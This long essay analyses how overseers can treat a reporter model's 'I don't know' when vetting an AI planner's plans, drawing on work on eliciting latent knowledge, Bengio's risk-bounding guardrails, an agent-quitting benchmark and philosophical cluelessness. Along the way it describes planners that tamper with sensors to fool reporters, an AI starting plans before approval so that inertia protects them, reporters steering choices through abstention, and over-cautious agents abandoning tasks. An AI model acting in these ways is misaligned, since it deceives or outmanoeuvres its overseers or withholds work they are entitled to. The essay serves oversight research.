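Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against inferring intentions from behaviour like this. They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

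Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known sandbagging study. Researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. We would expect this from models that follow instructions, so it doesn't show that they would underperform without being told to. Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating the more mundane explanations in advance and including control conditions that could confirm them.

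A reporter may say "I don't know" for reasons other than hiding information, including real ignorance, a reaction to the wording of the question, and a habit learned from puzzled labellers. Overseers could run the same tests on a copy of the reporter that never had the information. If the copy abstains just as often and gives the same answers to related questions, the original's behaviour is not evidence that it was hiding anything. An answer can be evasive whatever the motive, so a positive result justifies correcting the reporter without claiming that it is scheming.

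Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if evasion is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 abstentions are evasive, and a test catches half of the evasive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, which are roughly the rates for the forced-choice tests for memory loss. The test would flag 50 evasive answers and 495 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be evasive.

The next table compares this test with two lie detectors. Developers of an earlier probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how its threshold was set and corrected the detection rate to 73.2%. The last row assumes that the best of their activation-based detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, catches 65% of evasions and flags 35% of honest answers.

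| Test | Flagged answers that are evasive, if 1% of abstentions are | If 10% are | If 45% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probe | 43% | 89% | 98% |
| Forced choice | 9% | 53% | 89% |
| Detector on models trained to lie | 2% | 17% | 60% |

The last column resembles some insurance cases. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of claimants had abnormal scores on effort tests. A test that works well for those claimants could be almost useless for a reporter that rarely evades.

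Overseers can get a more reliable verdict by combining tests. If evasion accounts for 1% of abstentions, and three independent tests each have the same error rates as the forced-choice test, an answer flagged by all three has a 91% chance of being evasive. But all three would flag only one evasion in eight. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same harmless quirk can set off two tests, combining them adds much less than combining two that rely on different kinds of evidence.

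## Whether "I don't know" should block a plan

Even when overseers are sure that an "I don't know" is genuine, they have to decide whether to allow the plan. They could block every plan whose safety the reporter can't judge, which is the veto default. They could allow every such plan unless they have other evidence against it. Or they could estimate the probability that the plan will cause harm, and allow it only if that probability is low enough.

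### The break-even probability

Suppose a safe plan brings a benefit *B*, a harmful plan causes a loss *L*, and blocking a plan brings neither. Let *q* be the probability that a plan is harmful, given that the reporter abstained on it. The expected value of allowing the plan is then:

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L*

This is positive, so the overseer should allow the plan, when:

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

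With a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 100, the limit is 10/110, or about 9%. If the benefit is 5 and the loss is still 100, the limit is 4.8%, as in the earlier examples, where blocking a safe plan had a loss of 5. With a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 10,000, the limit is 0.1%.

The two reporters that each abstained on 30 of 1,000 plans show how much the decision to block depends on *q*. The table gives the total value of each decision for those 30 plans, with *B* = 10 and *L* = 100.

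| Reporter | Share of the 30 plans that are harmful | Block all 30 | Allow all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 67% | 0 | −1,900 |
| Random | 2% | 0 | +234 |

Overseers should block the selective reporter's 30 plans and allow the random reporter's. If they don't know which kind of reporter they have, they should block the plans unless they are about 89% sure that the abstentions were random, because wrongly allowing the plans loses 1,900 and wrongly blocking them loses only 234.

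To estimate *q*, overseers could investigate a sample of the plans on which the reporter abstained. If 32 in a row were harmless, they could be 95% confident that *q* was below 9%. They would need about 3,000 harmless plans in a row to show with the same confidence that *q* was below 0.1%. Overseers will rarely have that many thoroughly checked cases, so when a catastrophe is possible, the third rule will still usually lead to a veto.

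A single estimate also mixes different kinds of abstention. A reporter that abstains because a random-number generator controls the lock has effectively given the odds, and at 50% the overseer should block the plan without further study. The overseer should record outcomes separately for abstentions caused by an unfamiliar machine. Separate records work only if the reporter can identify why it abstained, and the language models that Ren and colleagues tested were poor at this.

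### The argument for a veto

The case for always blocking rests on four premises:

1. If a plan turns out well, basic questions about safety have clear answers.
2. A good reporter can give those answers whenever they are clear.
3. Overseers can achieve most of what they want with plans that have clear answers.
4. If overseers allow unclear plans, the planner will find the harmful ones.

Together, the first two premises make "I don't know" a sign that something is wrong. Blocking the plan sacrifices little under the third premise, and the last premise makes allowing it dangerous.

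The premise about clear answers comes from Christiano and colleagues. They argue that in a world that is going well, we can tell whether people are safe without unfamiliar concepts or borderline judgements, and that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. They use this to explain why a reporter need not answer ambiguous questions correctly. Overseers can use the premise to veto a plan only if they add their own rule that an ambiguous answer counts as a "no".

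Some ambiguity is harmless, though. As with the strawberry built from scratch, overseers can respond by asking about causes. It is more worrying if the reporter also answers "I don't know" when asked why the diamond still appears to be there, because an undisturbed diamond has a simple explanation that a good reporter should be able to give.

The premise that a good reporter can answer whenever there is a clear answer is weaker. If the vault's lights go out for ten seconds, the diamond is definitely either there or not, but the predictor may lack the evidence to tell, even if nothing has gone wrong. The argument from ambiguity therefore supports a veto when the question has stopped making sense, but it has little bearing on ordinary ignorance, for which overseers still need an estimate of *q*.

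How much is lost when "I don't know" blocks a plan depends on the task. In their wider proposal, Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complex plans for them. That seems reasonable for a vault, where locking the door is useful and easy to understand. In drug research, almost any plan worth trying has an uncertain outcome, so vetoing all of them would stop the work.

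Because the planner searches through many plans, a measured *q* can be misleading. Suppose a reporter abstains on half of all possible plans, and one in 50 of the plans it abstains on tampers with the camera. For a plan picked at random, *q* is 2%, well under the 9% limit. But the planner picks the plan with the best-looking footage, and tampering might produce the best footage. If it does, a planner that examines 100 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that tampers and proposing it. Overseers must therefore estimate *q* from plans that the planner actually chose, after the same amount of searching.

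Christiano and colleagues describe a similar incentive to choose plans that fool a human simulator. If the planner's score depends on such a reporter's answers, the SmartVault gains by tampering whenever a human would miss the tampering. In both cases, the incentive exists only if tampering scores higher than honest success. If simple plans already produce perfect footage, the planner gains nothing by choosing harmful ones.

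### A guardrail that acts on the worst plausible case

Overseers who can't measure the probability of harm may still be able to calculate an upper limit for it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks this limit before an AI takes each action, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

The problem can be compared to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority could outvote the one member who is right about a danger. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm any member gives, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that.

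In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The upper limit is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. An invented example has four theories about one plan:

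| Theory | Probability of the theory | Share of the running total | Probability of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 8.1%. An overseer with a 9% limit who relied on that average would allow the plan. With α = 10%, the guardrail keeps the first three theories, gets an upper bound of 40%, and blocks the plan. With α = 20%, it keeps only the first two and gets an upper bound of 2%, so it is less cautious than the average.

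Bengio and colleagues proved that the upper limit holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that:

α < δ × (the initial probability of the correct theory)

The proof still holds if the kind of data changes over time, but α may have to be tiny. If 1,024 theories start out equally likely and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.005%, so the guardrail keeps almost every theory that the data haven't practically ruled out.

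They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has known features, and a hidden rule determines which features raise the payout. The agent learns from the payouts and favours the arms it expects to pay most. A run lasts up to 25 turns, but it ends early if a payout is too high, because the machine explodes. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous.

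Over 10,000 runs, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average prediction. Getting a strong guarantee therefore meant giving up most of the reward, and Bengio and colleagues list limiting this over-caution as an open problem.

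Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities did badly when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. The 9% break-even limit has the same weakness. Overseers who approve 25 plans, each with a 9% risk, have a 91% chance of at least one harmful outcome. If the harm would also end the project, *L* has to include the lost benefits of all later plans, which lowers the limit.

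The design's ability to keep more than one theory suits the SmartVault. As long as the sensors work, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the sensors will record harm fit the data equally well. A system that kept only one might keep the wrong one. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both, so it can block the first attempt to tamper if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

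The guarantee assumes that the correct theory is among the candidates and that the system can calculate the probabilities accurately. Bengio and colleagues plan to estimate them with neural networks, and they ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit the networks' errors.

### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that can block an action if its estimated risk is above a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition covers unclear questions, such as whether the diamond is still the same one after a thief replaces its atoms one by one. On at least one reasonable interpretation the original diamond is gone, so the guardrail would block a plan that allowed this without having to settle the question.

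The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm) by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It would release an answer that raises the risk from 30% to 31%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.05.

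The 2026 paper also bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of harm too far even behind the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. If the share were one in a million and training increased it at most a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but doesn't measure them. It also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, such as those caused by missing data.

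### Objections to blocking

Blocking a plan can itself lead to harm. Suppose a thief is already in the building and the plan might stop her. If blocking it leads to the loss *L* with probability *r*, the overseer should allow the plan when:

*q* < (*B* + *r* × *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

With *r* = 30%, the limit rises from 9% to 36%. Overseers can reduce this problem by preparing a fallback they have already checked is safe, such as locking the doors and calling a guard. Blocking the plan then means using the fallback instead of doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says an AI that acts needs a conservative default for when its guardrail blocks something. In a related discussion, Christiano and colleagues warn against trusting whatever would happen by default, since another sophisticated adversary may have caused it.

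If vetoes are frequent, people will start to override them. A reporter that rarely abstains on single questions can still block most long plans, as with the 50-step plans, and overseers with deadlines would probably approve many of those anyway. Competition adds to the pressure to approve them. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding AI systems that choose plans people can't understand, but worry that if such systems are very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them despite the risk.

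Overseers can keep a veto credible by applying it only to questions whose answers could change the decision, and by saying in advance what evidence would lift it. If someone overrides a veto, recording the outcome helps estimate *q*. But a theft that nobody notices would go into the record as a success, so someone also has to check the vault independently.

A reporter that can block plans by abstaining has some control over which plans go ahead. If a planner offers ten plans and the reporter abstains on nine, it has in effect chosen the tenth. It may do this without any motive, since a reporter that abstains on unfamiliar plans will consistently favour those that resemble its training data, even if better ones exist.

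The danger is greater if the reporter has learned to prefer some outcomes. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by never rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecast affects the odds. Under their symmetry condition, a predictor that pushes the number towards +10 from one side must push it equally towards −10 from the other, so it can't steer the number to +10 from everywhere, though it could still hold it at zero. They also concede that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Overseers could add a simpler safeguard by investigating a random sample of blocked plans to check whether the reporter's abstentions consistently favour one kind of result.

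A veto also changes what the planner searches for. A plan that merely confuses the reporter no longer succeeds, so a harmful plan gets through only if the reporter confidently calls it safe. If one plan in 100 tampers with the camera and makes the reporter abstain, while one in 10,000 tampers with it and is called safe, the veto cuts the number of tampering plans that get through by a factor of about 100.

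| Plans examined | Chance of finding one that makes the reporter abstain | Chance of finding one that the reporter wrongly calls safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

In this example, a veto means the planner has to examine about 100 times as many plans to have the same chance of finding a harmful one that gets through. That is a large gain if overseers limit the search, but a powerful planner could overcome it. The estimate is for a planner that examines plans at random, and one that learned from the reporter's answers would find the errors sooner.

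Christiano and colleagues suggest using several different reporters and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They expect that a reporter that did well in training but fails on harder plans will answer as a human would. A human wouldn't have noticed the hidden theft, so a warning from even one reporter deserves attention. This reasoning no longer holds if developers train the reporters to sound alarming or to disagree for the sake of variety.

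If overseers blocked a plan whenever any reporter abstained, they would block many plans. With ten reporters that each abstained independently on 3% of plans, at least one would abstain on 26% of them. Overseers could instead block a plan when any reporter warns of tampering, and investigate further when one only abstains.

Using several reporters still offers little protection if they all read the same predictor and the planner has information that the predictor lacks. Even a direct translator would then honestly report that a harmful plan is safe. Giving the reporters access to the planner's internal activations might fix this.

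### What happens when AI agents can stop

Experiments on language models give some idea of what is lost when an agent stops. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit a task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith without making clear which person that is. An agent that can quit may stop and ask, when it might otherwise have let the wrong person in.

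The researchers used 144 scenarios in which another model simulated tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users meant no harm, but their instructions left out important details. One prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. A stricter one said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, so the agent's own uncertainty was meant to block the plan by default. A language model scored the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

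The stricter prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The next table shows the stricter prompt's effect on four of the models.

| Model | Share of tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
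| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The averages slightly understate how much quitting reduced helpfulness. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety, and their helpfulness rose slightly. Most of the open-weight models rarely quit, so quitting probably doesn't explain much of that rise.

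Even a loss of 0.10 in helpfulness is small, but most of the agents had little to lose because they started at only about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues also chose scenarios in which quitting was often sensible. The experiment therefore supports a veto for risky, underspecified tasks, but doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary tasks. GPT-5's result is encouraging because it quit far less often than Claude 4 Sonnet but was nearly as safe and much more helpful.

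### Between blocking and allowing

Overseers often have better options than approving a plan as it stands or rejecting it for good. For example, they can ask the reporter whether each step is safe. If the reporter can judge 49 of a plan's 50 steps, the planner may be able to replace the remaining one.

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, uses a guardrail that makes this kind of revision automatic. When the guardrail blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. But repeated revision can become a search for a version the guardrail misses. If each new version of a harmful plan has a 2% chance of getting past the guardrail, the chance that at least one of 50 versions will is 64%. Overseers should cap the number of revisions and become more suspicious of a plan that has needed many.

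Delaying a plan makes sense if new information is coming. If the delay would reveal for certain whether the plan is harmful, waiting is worth at most the smaller of *q* × *L* and (1 − *q*) × *B*. With *B* = 10 and *L* = 100, that is 2 when *q* is 2%, about 9 when *q* is 9%, and 3.3 when *q* is 67%. Waiting is therefore most valuable near the break-even probability, where the overseer is least sure what to do. If no new information will arrive, delaying the plan has the same effect as vetoing it.

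A smaller trial can supply the missing information. Suppose *q* is 20%, so that allowing the plan at once has an expected value of −12. The overseer first tries the plan with a diamond worth a tenth as much, and uses the real one only if the trial seems to go well. If the trial always exposes a harmful plan, the expected value is +6. If it exposes only half of them, the value is −4, which is worse than blocking. The trial has to expose at least 70% of harmful plans to be worthwhile. Someone has to open the vault to check the result, because the plan might tamper with the camera. A trial also fails if the plan works differently when the stakes are low, for example because the thief only wants the real diamond.

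Making a plan reversible lowers the loss instead. If the owner could always recover 80% of it, *L* would fall from 100 to 20 and the break-even probability would rise from 9% to 33%. But overseers can only reverse a harm that they notice. If they noticed half of all thefts, the expected loss would be 60 and the break-even probability only 14%. For a plan that might hide its own effects, a sensor that the planner can't reach may therefore help more than a better way to undo the damage.

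## Abstention about a plan's long-run effects

Trials and reversible plans help only when harm appears soon enough for someone to act on it. Overseers may also want to know whether a plan will be good in the long run. A truthful reporter might have to answer "I don't know" for every plan, and for doing nothing. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness.

### How small actions come to have large effects

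The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates it with the story of Johann Kühberger, a boy who is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, anything that helped put Kühberger by the river that day, including his parents' decision to have a child, contributed to what Hitler later did.

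Trivial actions can matter as much. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping someone across a road, which delays other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and affects other people in turn. A plan that keeps a guard at the vault for an extra minute would have effects like these, but so would letting the guard leave on time.

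Greaves argues that a plan's unforeseeable effects neither fade with time nor actually cancel out. Suppose a plan has a known benefit of 10 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Many cancel, but on average they still add up to about 80 in one direction or the other. The plan then has only about a 54% chance of turning out better than doing nothing. With a million such effects, the chance is barely above 50%. If overseers ask whether a plan will actually turn out better than doing nothing, the reporter's credence will always be close to 50%, so it should abstain at any sensible threshold.

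### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation

The plan in this example still has an expected value of exactly 10, because the unforeseeable effects average zero. Greaves thinks this reasoning resolves what she calls simple cases. Helping a stranger across the road could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping could do so just as plausibly. The two possibilities deserve equal credence, so only the foreseeable effects make a difference to the expected value.

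Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If a book's colour is unknown, for example, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" seems to give red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that a restricted version must still be true, even if nobody can yet state it exactly. Without one, for example, statisticians would have no basis for the starting assumptions they use to interpret medical trials.

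Other philosophers also think Lenman is too pessimistic. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that hidden high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, however, rejects Greaves's distinction between simple cases and harder ones, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

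If Greaves is right about simple cases, a reporter doesn't need to abstain when overseers ask about expected value. It can say that the plan is worth 10 in expectation and that the actual result is close to a coin toss. Its answer could also cover more effects than a human's would, because a good predictor can foresee effects that people can't.

### When the arguments conflict

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real threat in complex cases. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think that they tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

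Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. Mogensen cites studies on both sides. A larger population could strain the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. These arguments lack the symmetry of the two stories about the dictator, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as balanced.

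The indirect effects could also be far larger than the direct ones. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, raising the risk by one in ten quadrillion would outweigh saving one life. Nobody can say whether a donation for bed nets changes the risk by that much, or in which direction.

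Mogensen therefore argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 per wish. He doesn't recommend the wish charity either. He admits that he can't prove the uncertainty is wide enough to support this conclusion, and he relies partly on intuition.

Greaves points out that choosing a job or giving up caffeine can have the same structure, yet most people make these choices without much distress. This may mean that the distress is misplaced in the charity case too, or that her three conditions don't fully explain it. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) offers a less radical diagnosis, that the problem is fragile credences, which further evidence might change a great deal. A reporter could then give its best estimate and warn that it is fragile.

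### Outcomes that nobody has considered

People also fail to think of some outcomes and imagine others only vaguely. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, calls this unawareness and argues that it prevents us from comparing any strategies for improving the whole future.

One of his examples is research on controlling AI systems that might not share human values. He divides the future into a few broad outcomes and makes what he calls wild guesses about how the research would change their probabilities. The table shows one set of guesses. The two columns of values differ only in how good a future shaped by benevolent humans would be.

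| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has escaped human control | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research looks good on the first guess and bad on the second. DiGiovanni argues that either guess is defensible because "benevolent humans" covers so many possible futures. Dividing it into narrower categories would help only a little, because each would still cover very different futures.

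Outcomes that nobody has thought of also make a plan's long-run effects harder to judge. DiGiovanni asks what an advocate for the welfare of digital minds should conclude after realising that this advocacy might help a hostile AI win sympathy and take power. The discovery might mean that more bad surprises are likely. How much more likely depends on how people come up with such ideas, which their interests and social circles influence in ways they can't easily measure.

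A participant in an online discussion also titled *Cluelessness* replies that if a discovery shows which way an estimate is biased, people should correct the estimate. The participant also holds that probabilities should be precise. The reply works if the evidence of bias points in one direction, but DiGiovanni claims that it points in several, with no agreed way to combine them.

An AI predictor might consider outcomes that no human has thought of, which would reduce the problem. But the reporter could describe them only in terms that humans understand, and overseers would still have to decide how good each outcome was. The reporter's "I don't know" could therefore reflect both missing evidence and an unclear question.

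### Three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

When arguments conflict like this, a single credence can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Greaves and Mogensen consider representing a person's beliefs instead by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. Each function gives every plan an expected value, and the plan with the highest value may differ between functions.

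Suppose a plan will do either 20 units of good or 20 units of harm in the long run. One prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) gives it a 75% chance of doing good, so its expected value is +10. Another gives it a 35% chance, so its expected value is −6. The overseers have no reason to favour either prior, and keeping the status quo is worth 0 under both.

Overseers who use the worst-case rule judge each option by its lowest expected value across the priors. That value is −6 for the plan and 0 for the status quo, so they reject the plan.

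The maximality rule lets them choose any option unless another is better under every prior. The plan is better under one prior and the status quo under the other, so they may choose either. Mogensen finds faults in this rule but knows of no other rule that is better overall.

The economist Truman Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a rule of inertia, under which people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Here, the overseers prefer the plan only if it is better than the status quo under every prior. It isn't, so they keep the status quo.

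Now suppose the plan has already started, all its effects are still to come, and stopping it takes no money or effort. The priors and values are the same as before, but the plan is now the status quo. Stopping it is better under only one of the priors, so overseers who follow inertia let it run.

| Rule | If the plan has not started | If the plan is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | don't start it | stop it |
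| Maximality | either | either |
| Inertia | don't start it | let it run |

Under inertia, an AI that started its plans before asking for approval could therefore get the overseers to keep plans they would have rejected. The overseers could prevent this by defining the status quo as the last arrangement they knowingly approved. But after several years, returning to that arrangement might itself be a drastic change.

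### What each rule gets wrong

Bewley added inertia because he had dropped the usual assumption that people can rank any two options. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that without this assumption, people can make a series of choices that conflict. Suppose overseers who follow maximality approve the plan, then cancel it at a loss of 1 before it has any effect. Maximality permits both choices, because a certain loss of 1 is better than −6 under the pessimistic prior. But the overseers end up with −1 when they could have kept 0. With inertia, they would never have started the plan.

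Inertia can also make people refuse a certain gain. Mogensen describes a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga about two bets, which also applies to plans. One plan gains 15 if a larger population turns out to be good and loses 10 if it turns out to be bad. A second plan does the reverse, so running both gains 5 whatever happens. If the priors put the probability that a larger population is good between 20% and 80%, each plan alone has an expected value between −5 and +10, depending on the prior. Overseers who apply inertia to one plan at a time reject both and miss the certain gain of 5. Under maximality, they may make the same mistake. They can avoid it by also asking the reporter about combinations of plans.

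The worst-case rule is very pessimistic, because one unfavorable prior can outweigh any number of favorable ones. It also depends on doing nothing being worth 0 under every prior, which is doubtful if inaction has unknown long-run effects too. Suppose instead that the values are as follows.

| Option | Optimistic prior | Pessimistic prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plan | −10 | −6 | −10 |
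| Do nothing | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The plan is still 10 better than doing nothing under one prior and 6 worse under the other. But the worst case for doing nothing is now lower than the worst case for the plan, so overseers who follow the worst-case rule should run the plan. Maximality and inertia depend only on the differences between the options, so they give the same results as before.

Someone who rejects sets of probabilities could give each prior a weight. With equal weights, the plan in the original example is worth +2, and it is worth more than 0 if the optimistic prior's weight is above 37.5%. The reporter can tell overseers this threshold even if it has no view about the right weights, so that they know what their decision depends on.

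*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores whether a set of priors can support an option to some degree even if some of the priors don't favour it. Suppose the set contains every probability of doing good from 35% to 75%, and the plan is worth running if the probability is above 50%. That is true for 63% of the range, but if the range is measured in odds, the share is 81%. The degree of support therefore depends on the scale, much as the probability that a book is red depends on how someone lists the possible colours.

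### What a veto on this question would do

If overseers block every plan whose long-run value the reporter can't judge, they will block every plan. They are then left with doing nothing, but the reporter can't judge the long-run value of that either. Applying the veto to inaction as well would forbid every option and give no guidance, while exempting inaction would protect whatever is already happening, as Bewley's inertia does.

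Greaves considers another rule that fails to settle the choice, under which an act is permissible only if no alternative is better under any prior. In the example, the status quo is better than the plan under one prior and worse under the other, so the rule forbids both. She doubts that this explains why cluelessness feels so troubling, because if everything is equally forbidden, people might as well pick at random.

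The argument for a veto depended on the assumption that overseers could get most of what they want from plans with clear answers, but no plan has a clear answer to this question. The break-even formula doesn't settle it either, because the break-even probability of harm in the example is 50%, while the probability of harm is 25% under one prior and 65% under the other.

If a reporter would abstain on a question about any plan, its abstention also gives overseers no information about the particular plan they are evaluating. Tampering may explain why a reporter can't say whether the diamond is on its pedestal, but it isn't why the reporter can't say whether a new lock will leave humanity better off in a thousand years. Overseers should therefore veto a plan over an abstention only when a good reporter can answer the same question about at least some plans.

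### Questions a reporter can answer instead

A reporter may be able to compare two plans even if it can't say what either is worth. Greaves notes that finding the expected value of each act is much harder than finding which is higher. Suppose a second plan is the same as the first but wastes one unit of money, so it is worth +9 under one prior and −7 under the other. The first plan is better under both priors, although neither plan is comparable with doing nothing.

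Comparisons become unreliable when plans differ in ways that could matter in the long run, as the two charities do. The planner may still be able to find a plan that is better than doing nothing under both priors, such as one worth +4 under one and +1 under the other. Overseers could accept that plan even under inertia. But as DiGiovanni points out, a plan that is clearly better than doing nothing isn't always preferable to a plan that isn't clearly better. The plan worth +10 or −6 is better than the new one under the optimistic prior and worse under the pessimistic one.

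Overseers can also ask about near-term safety, such as whether anyone will be hurt in the next 24 hours or whether the diamond will still be there tomorrow. These questions are clear, and someone can check the answers soon afterwards. But the planner might find plans whose harm begins on the second day. Asking about a longer period would catch more of these plans, but the reporter would probably have to abstain more often.

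Asking whether a plan can be reversed helps with some delayed harm. In the original example, suppose overseers can try the plan at a cost of 1 and undo it completely unless they learn that it is doing good. If the trial always reveals the truth, its expected value is 0.75 × 20 − 1 = 14 under the optimistic prior and 0.35 × 20 − 1 = 6 under the pessimistic one. Under either prior, that is better than running the plan outright or doing nothing. Even if the trial has only a 15% chance of revealing the truth in time, it is slightly better than doing nothing under both priors. But that chance may be close to zero for effects that take centuries to appear.

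Overseers can instead ask whether a plan preserves their options, for example whether they will still have the money, information and authority to change course next year. The reporter can answer these questions in much more detail than "Will this be good for the world?" Keeping options open can still do harm, because money saved for later can't pay for something urgent now, and a delay might let someone else make an irreversible choice first.

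### Leaving later judgments to one's future self

Christiano and colleagues build a longer-term proposal from such short-term questions. People judge only what they would want for the next day, including which version of themselves they would trust to make the following day's decisions. Each chosen self does the same in turn, so nobody has to decide today what would make the distant future good.

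Until people have worked out what they want, the AI keeps them safe and acquires what the proposal calls "flexible influence", meaning resources and power they can use later. The AI must still predict whether a plan will leave future people safe and in control, which can be hard. Christiano and colleagues expect it to manage this if it is as capable as any AI competing with it, because a hostile AI that gathers resources for future copies of itself has to make similar predictions about its successors. If no AI can plan that far ahead, a friendly one doesn't need to either.

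Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proposal. People looking at themselves a day from now can tell whether they have eaten or been shot, but they can't always tell whether a clever conversation has manipulated them or a virus has begun to change their values. ARC's narrow form of elicitation wouldn't reveal the manipulation or the virus, because it lets the reporter attribute such causes to chance. Even if each day carried a 0.1% chance of undetected manipulation, the chance of at least one case in ten years would be about 97%.

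Christiano and colleagues rely on such manipulation being rare unless someone deliberately brings it about, and don't try to make the reporter detect it. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips. Beforehand, the person would not have preferred this advertisement to many others, and in almost all the worlds where they saw a different one, they would think the paperclips were a bad outcome. The AI should therefore give weight to the judgments people would reach across all the worlds that looked equally good in advance, not just the actual one.

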